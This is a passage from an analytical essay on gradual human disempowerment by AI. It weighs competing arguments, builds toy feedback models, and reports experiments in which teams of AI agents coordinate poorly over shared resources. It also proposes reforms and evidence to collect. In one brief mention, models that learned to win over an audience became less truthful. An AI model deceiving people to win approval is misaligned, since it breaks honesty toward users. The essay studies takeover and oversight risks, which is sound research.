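Critch accepts that supporting people would take few resources in the long run, but thinks that ignoring them could be a real advantage early on. For example, one country might develop a business culture in which only efficiency matters, which makes it more productive and puts pressure on rival countries to copy it. Christiano asked why people who care only about efficiency should gain influence faster than those who care about human welfare and also invest for the future. Critch answered that groups with simple aims, such as maximum production, can cooperate more easily with one another. Christiano objected that a manufacturer that freely shared its methods with foreign competitors would do worse than one that sold them.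 That objection is persuasive, and Critch's argument still needs an advantage that is large, lasting and not equally available to people with other values.

Competition is likely to threaten people's jobs more than their ownership of firms. If software can manage a bakery as well as a person for a fifth of the price, a bakery that insists on a human manager has higher costs than its rivals. Paying its profits to a human owner costs the bakery no more than paying the same amount to anybody else. Competition could therefore remove people from most jobs and still leave some of them with the wealth.

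It also matters whether keeping people in charge sets a team back once or slows its growth every year. A team might spend a few months making sure its AI is trustworthy, fall 20 percent behind a reckless competitor, and then stay 20 percent behind. But if human oversight makes the team grow 2 percentage points a year more slowly, its size relative to the competitor will halve in about 35 years and fall to about a seventh in 100.

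### Everyone, or nearly everyone

Tom Davidson, who studies the risks of advanced AI, argued in 2025 that the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment depend on misaligned AI or end with a few people holding power. If wages disappear, income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. They can have AI invest for them, and governments can tax whatever AI systems earn. People who own most of the wealth can also decide which films and ideas AI produces, because they pay for them. Davidson agrees that most citizens could lose their influence over the state, but finds it hard to see how the heads of governments and AI companies would lose theirs. There are only a few dozen of them, and if their AI told them the truth, they would know what was coming and have good reason to coordinate.

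Davidson thinks that scenarios in which everyone loses power despite aligned AI are coherent, but about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. Davidson also expects the slow pace of such a loss to help, since people could study the problem as it developed and respond with much better tools.

Jan Kulveit answered that much depends on what "aligned" means. If it means that an AI does what its developer wants and approves of, gradual disempowerment remains possible. If it means that AI faithfully carries out what humanity would want on reflection, the problem is solved, but that is a very demanding standard.

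Kulveit also distinguished formal power from real power. The British tax authority collects money in the name of the king, who now has almost no say in how the government spends it. A person whose AI invests and spends on their behalf could likewise own the money but have little say in how it is used. Owners would depend more heavily on the state to enforce their property rights. Institutions might train AI to serve the institution instead of whoever currently runs it, and chief executives often already serve their company more than they control it. Rich consumers can't fully control culture if culture shapes what they want.

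One reader objected that the example of the king sounds more like a takeover followed by surrender than a gradual loss nobody noticed. English kings lost much of their power through civil war, the execution of Charles I and the overthrow of James II, and later monarchs gave up more partly because they had seen what happened to those who refused.

Davidson's doubt about the last few dozen people is reasonable, since they would have the most warning and the fewest people to bargain with. Kulveit's reply is better as an account of how everyone else might lose power. It may make little practical difference to most citizens whether a few people still rule or nobody does. But it matters for responsibility, because if a few people do rule, the rest can at least identify who could have acted differently.

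### Opposition

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios like this one include only feedback that makes matters worse. They describe a society that slides toward catastrophe without serious opposition, whereas in practice people interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight over it. Jedlička lists several social mechanisms that could redirect or reverse the process. Movements for and against AI may form, countries may adopt it at different speeds, and people may resist simply because they feel that something threatens their freedom. Beliefs alone can have large effects, as when customers who wrongly expect a bank to fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail. Jedlička uses *social singularity* to mean a sudden break in society caused by the expectation of very advanced AI, possibly before such AI exists.

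This criticism is only partly fair to Kulveit and colleagues, who discuss elections, protest and the slow growth of public resistance to harmful technologies. But they mostly treat these as protections that AI would weaken, and new countermeasures as work for their readers. They say little about how far an alarmed public would push back without their advice.

Suppose that every year AI takes over 10 percent of the decisions that people still make, while public opposition wins back 5 percent of those AI makes. People's share of decisions falls at first but settles at one third, where the yearly losses and gains are equal. Without the opposition, it would fall toward zero.

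Now suppose that opposition becomes less effective as people lose influence, so that when they make half of all decisions, they win back 2.5 percent of AI's decisions a year instead of 5 percent. Their share then falls to zero. To prevent this, opposition at full strength would have to win back more than 10 percent of AI's decisions a year.

Jedlička is therefore right that negative feedback could change the outcome, but that depends on whether the feedback keeps working as people lose the influence it is supposed to restore. Strikes stop working once employers no longer need the strikers. Votes may stay effective for longer, since their legal force doesn't depend on the voter having a job.

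### Groups that do badly without trying to

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* quotes a warning from a 2025 report by Lewis Hammond and colleagues that groups of AI agents could develop "goals that cannot be ascribed to any individual". It also points out that a group may lack safety properties that each of its members has. This can happen without the group having any goal, and two experiments provide fairly clear examples.

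*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared one AI agent serving several users with teams in which each user had their own agent. The comparison covered 77 scenarios in four simulated settings where the users had to share something scarce, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. The table gives results for two models whose agents could send each other messages or leave comments.

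| Setting and measure | Claude Opus 5, one agent | Claude Opus 5, separate agents | Claude Sonnet 5, one agent | Claude Sonnet 5, separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget: share of the best possible value | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Software release: share of the best possible value | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic: urgent patients seen on time, displaced patients rebooked | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

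In the fourth setting, which involved group meals and trips, the single agent honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as the teams did.

The reasons differed by task. With the shared computing budget, many agents in large teams never acted. As Sonnet 5 teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of agents that acted fell from 66 to 10 percent. At the clinic, agents often offered patients a waiting list or a later date instead of moving a routine appointment, as they should have. When ordering meals or booking trips, an agent often completed the order or booking before a colleague's message reached it.

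The remedies were just as specific. Instructions on booking urgent patients raised the clinic teams' success rate to 95.3 percent for Opus 5 and 91.8 percent for Sonnet 5, above the single agent in both cases. For group orders, Paliskara and colleagues reran failed episodes. With Opus 5, reruns with no changes succeeded 46 percent of the time, and letting only one lead agent check out barely helped. Blocking checkout until the agent had read its messages raised the success rate to 73 percent.

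When the researchers corrected the cause of the clinic's failures, the agents didn't find another way to fail, as a group with a harmful goal would. But the experiments were short, and no team grew or disappeared according to its results, so they provide little evidence about what years of competition would do. Handing every request to a single coordinating AI may prevent confusion, but it also gives one system control over what everybody gets, which is a trade-off for anyone worried about losing human influence.

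*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) describes an experiment in which the cause is even simpler. Near the end, nine agents each had one job left and could send it to server A, which had room for six jobs, or server B, which had room for two. They would complete eight jobs if at least six chose A and at least two chose B. When the agents were built on Claude Haiku 5.5, all nine chose A after learning that it had recovered from a failure, so they completed six jobs and left B idle. This happened in every run of the main comparison.

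Each agent was trying only to finish its own job, and A was a poor choice even for that. With eight others choosing A, a ninth had a two-in-three chance of success there and was certain to succeed at B. The waste was neither a goal nor a means to one. The agents had all received the same information, so they all responded in the same way. In tests with two other models, Ezaki and colleagues gave each agent a different number without saying what it was for, and the agents spread out more and completed more jobs.

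### What a reform would reveal

Suppose a country requires a person to make the final decision on every bank loan to a business. If people had been losing these decisions through drift, they should regain them, and nothing should act to undo the change. If there is a push toward cheap and fast lending, we should expect banks to look for ways around the rule. They might have staff approve the AI's recommendations without reading them, move their lending to companies the rule doesn't cover, or lobby for repeal.

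Both predictions differ from what would happen if something were acting to reduce human influence itself. We can tell the two cases apart by making human decisions as fast and cheap as the AI's, which might require a subsidy.

| Reading | After the rule takes effect | After human decisions become equally fast and cheap |
|---|---|---|
| Drift | People keep the decisions | Little changes |
| Push toward cheap, fast lending | Banks look for ways around the rule, especially if it costs them a lot | Banks stop looking |
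| Push against human influence | Somebody or something looks for ways around the rule | The search continues |

Under the middle reading, the loss of influence would keep coming back without being the goal, just as bakeries that switch fuels keep producing smoke without aiming to. The last reading would be correct only if some person, organisation or AI system gained from people's weakness or represented it as an aim. A government that wants no opposition is an obvious candidate, but on the evidence so far, a whole economy is not.

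Compensation can be measured roughly. Suppose the rule returns 600 loan decisions a day to people. A year later, lenders outside the rule make 400 more automated decisions a day than similar lenders in a neighbouring country without the rule. Bank staff also approve 100 loans a day without opening the file. In effect, 500 of the 600 decisions have gone back to AI, so the system has undone 83 percent of the reform. The comparison with the neighbouring country is essential because automation might have spread among these lenders even without the rule.

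Some reforms cause problems elsewhere without anyone trying to get around them. Kulveit and colleagues call this a shifted burden. If a government taxes AI profits and pays every citizen an income, it replaces lost wages, but citizens now depend on the state for their living, while the state no longer depends on their taxes. The reform itself created this dependence, though an observer might think the process had found a new route to the same end. Changing the design could help distinguish the two explanations. If the payments came from a fund that citizens owned and the government couldn't touch, a shifted burden should shrink, but companies trying to avoid the tax would try just as hard.

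### Which remedy fits

*Aligning individual AI systems* is most useful if the trouble comes from those systems' goals, as with a model that seeks reward whatever its users intend. It could also help against drift, since an honest AI adviser might warn people in time that they are losing influence. Christiano regards such alignment as the easiest way to make progress. Kulveit and colleagues reply that society as a whole could drift even if every AI system follows its instructions. In a small example, Ezaki's agents each pursued the job they were given, but the group still wasted capacity.

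*Weakening competition* makes sense if people would like to keep human oversight but would lose out to competitors if they were the only ones who did. Critch recommends reducing the pressure to produce to a tolerable level, finding more cooperative ways for companies to deal with one another, and giving individual AI systems strong preferences against pushing people aside. But a rule in one country may just move the activity abroad, and Kulveit and colleagues warn that the most powerful economies could then be those where people have the least influence. Companies that stop competing may also raise prices together, as the pricing algorithms illustrate. And if weaker competition leaves only two or three AI companies, it creates the concentration of power that worries Davidson.

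*Changing what is rewarded* keeps the competition but removes the advantage of leaving people out. If human review costs a company 2 percent of its sales, a 2 percent tax on sales made without it would cancel the saving from skipping review. Kulveit and colleagues suggest taxing AI revenue and using some of the money to subsidise human participation in important sectors. But the reward has to depend on the intended result. El and Zou's models learned to win over an audience, and some became less truthful. Similarly, a company that gets a tax break for employing human reviewers may hire people to approve work without checking it.

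Under the drift reading, all of this may be more than is needed. It could be enough to find each place where institutions used to depend on people and give those institutions another reason to pay attention to them, such as a legal right to appeal to a human official. Such repairs are relatively cheap, so trying some early is sensible. If they last, the country has avoided an expensive treaty. If companies and governments keep getting around them, that is a reason to change the incentives, provided people still have enough influence to do so.

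### Evidence worth collecting

Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking labour's share of GDP, the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI makes, how much popular culture comes from humans, and how complicated new laws are. Most of these would show how much influence people have, but drift, competition and a hostile goal would all produce a steady decline. They also recommend studying how a change in one system affects the others, which is closer to what is needed to tell these causes apart.

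Comparing organisations that face different amounts of competition would help show whether competition drives gradual disempowerment. If it does, AI should replace human decision-makers faster in trucking or online retail than in a local water monopoly that is equally able to use the technology. If managers hand over decisions mainly because it is convenient, the monopoly may do so just as quickly.

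Looking for cases where human involvement is profitable would also help. Some customers will probably pay more to speak to a person. Where they do, a process that pushes toward profit should bring people back, and give them real authority if customers can tell the difference. If an organisation keeps removing people even where this loses it money, the reason might be habit, a bad forecast or an aim somebody hasn't admitted to. Changing the manager, the AI model and the bonus scheme one at a time would help find out which.

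Repealed rules also provide evidence. If a country requires human approval for ten years and then drops the requirement, a strong push toward automation should make human approval disappear within months. It might last for years under drift alone, since nobody would be in a hurry to remove it.
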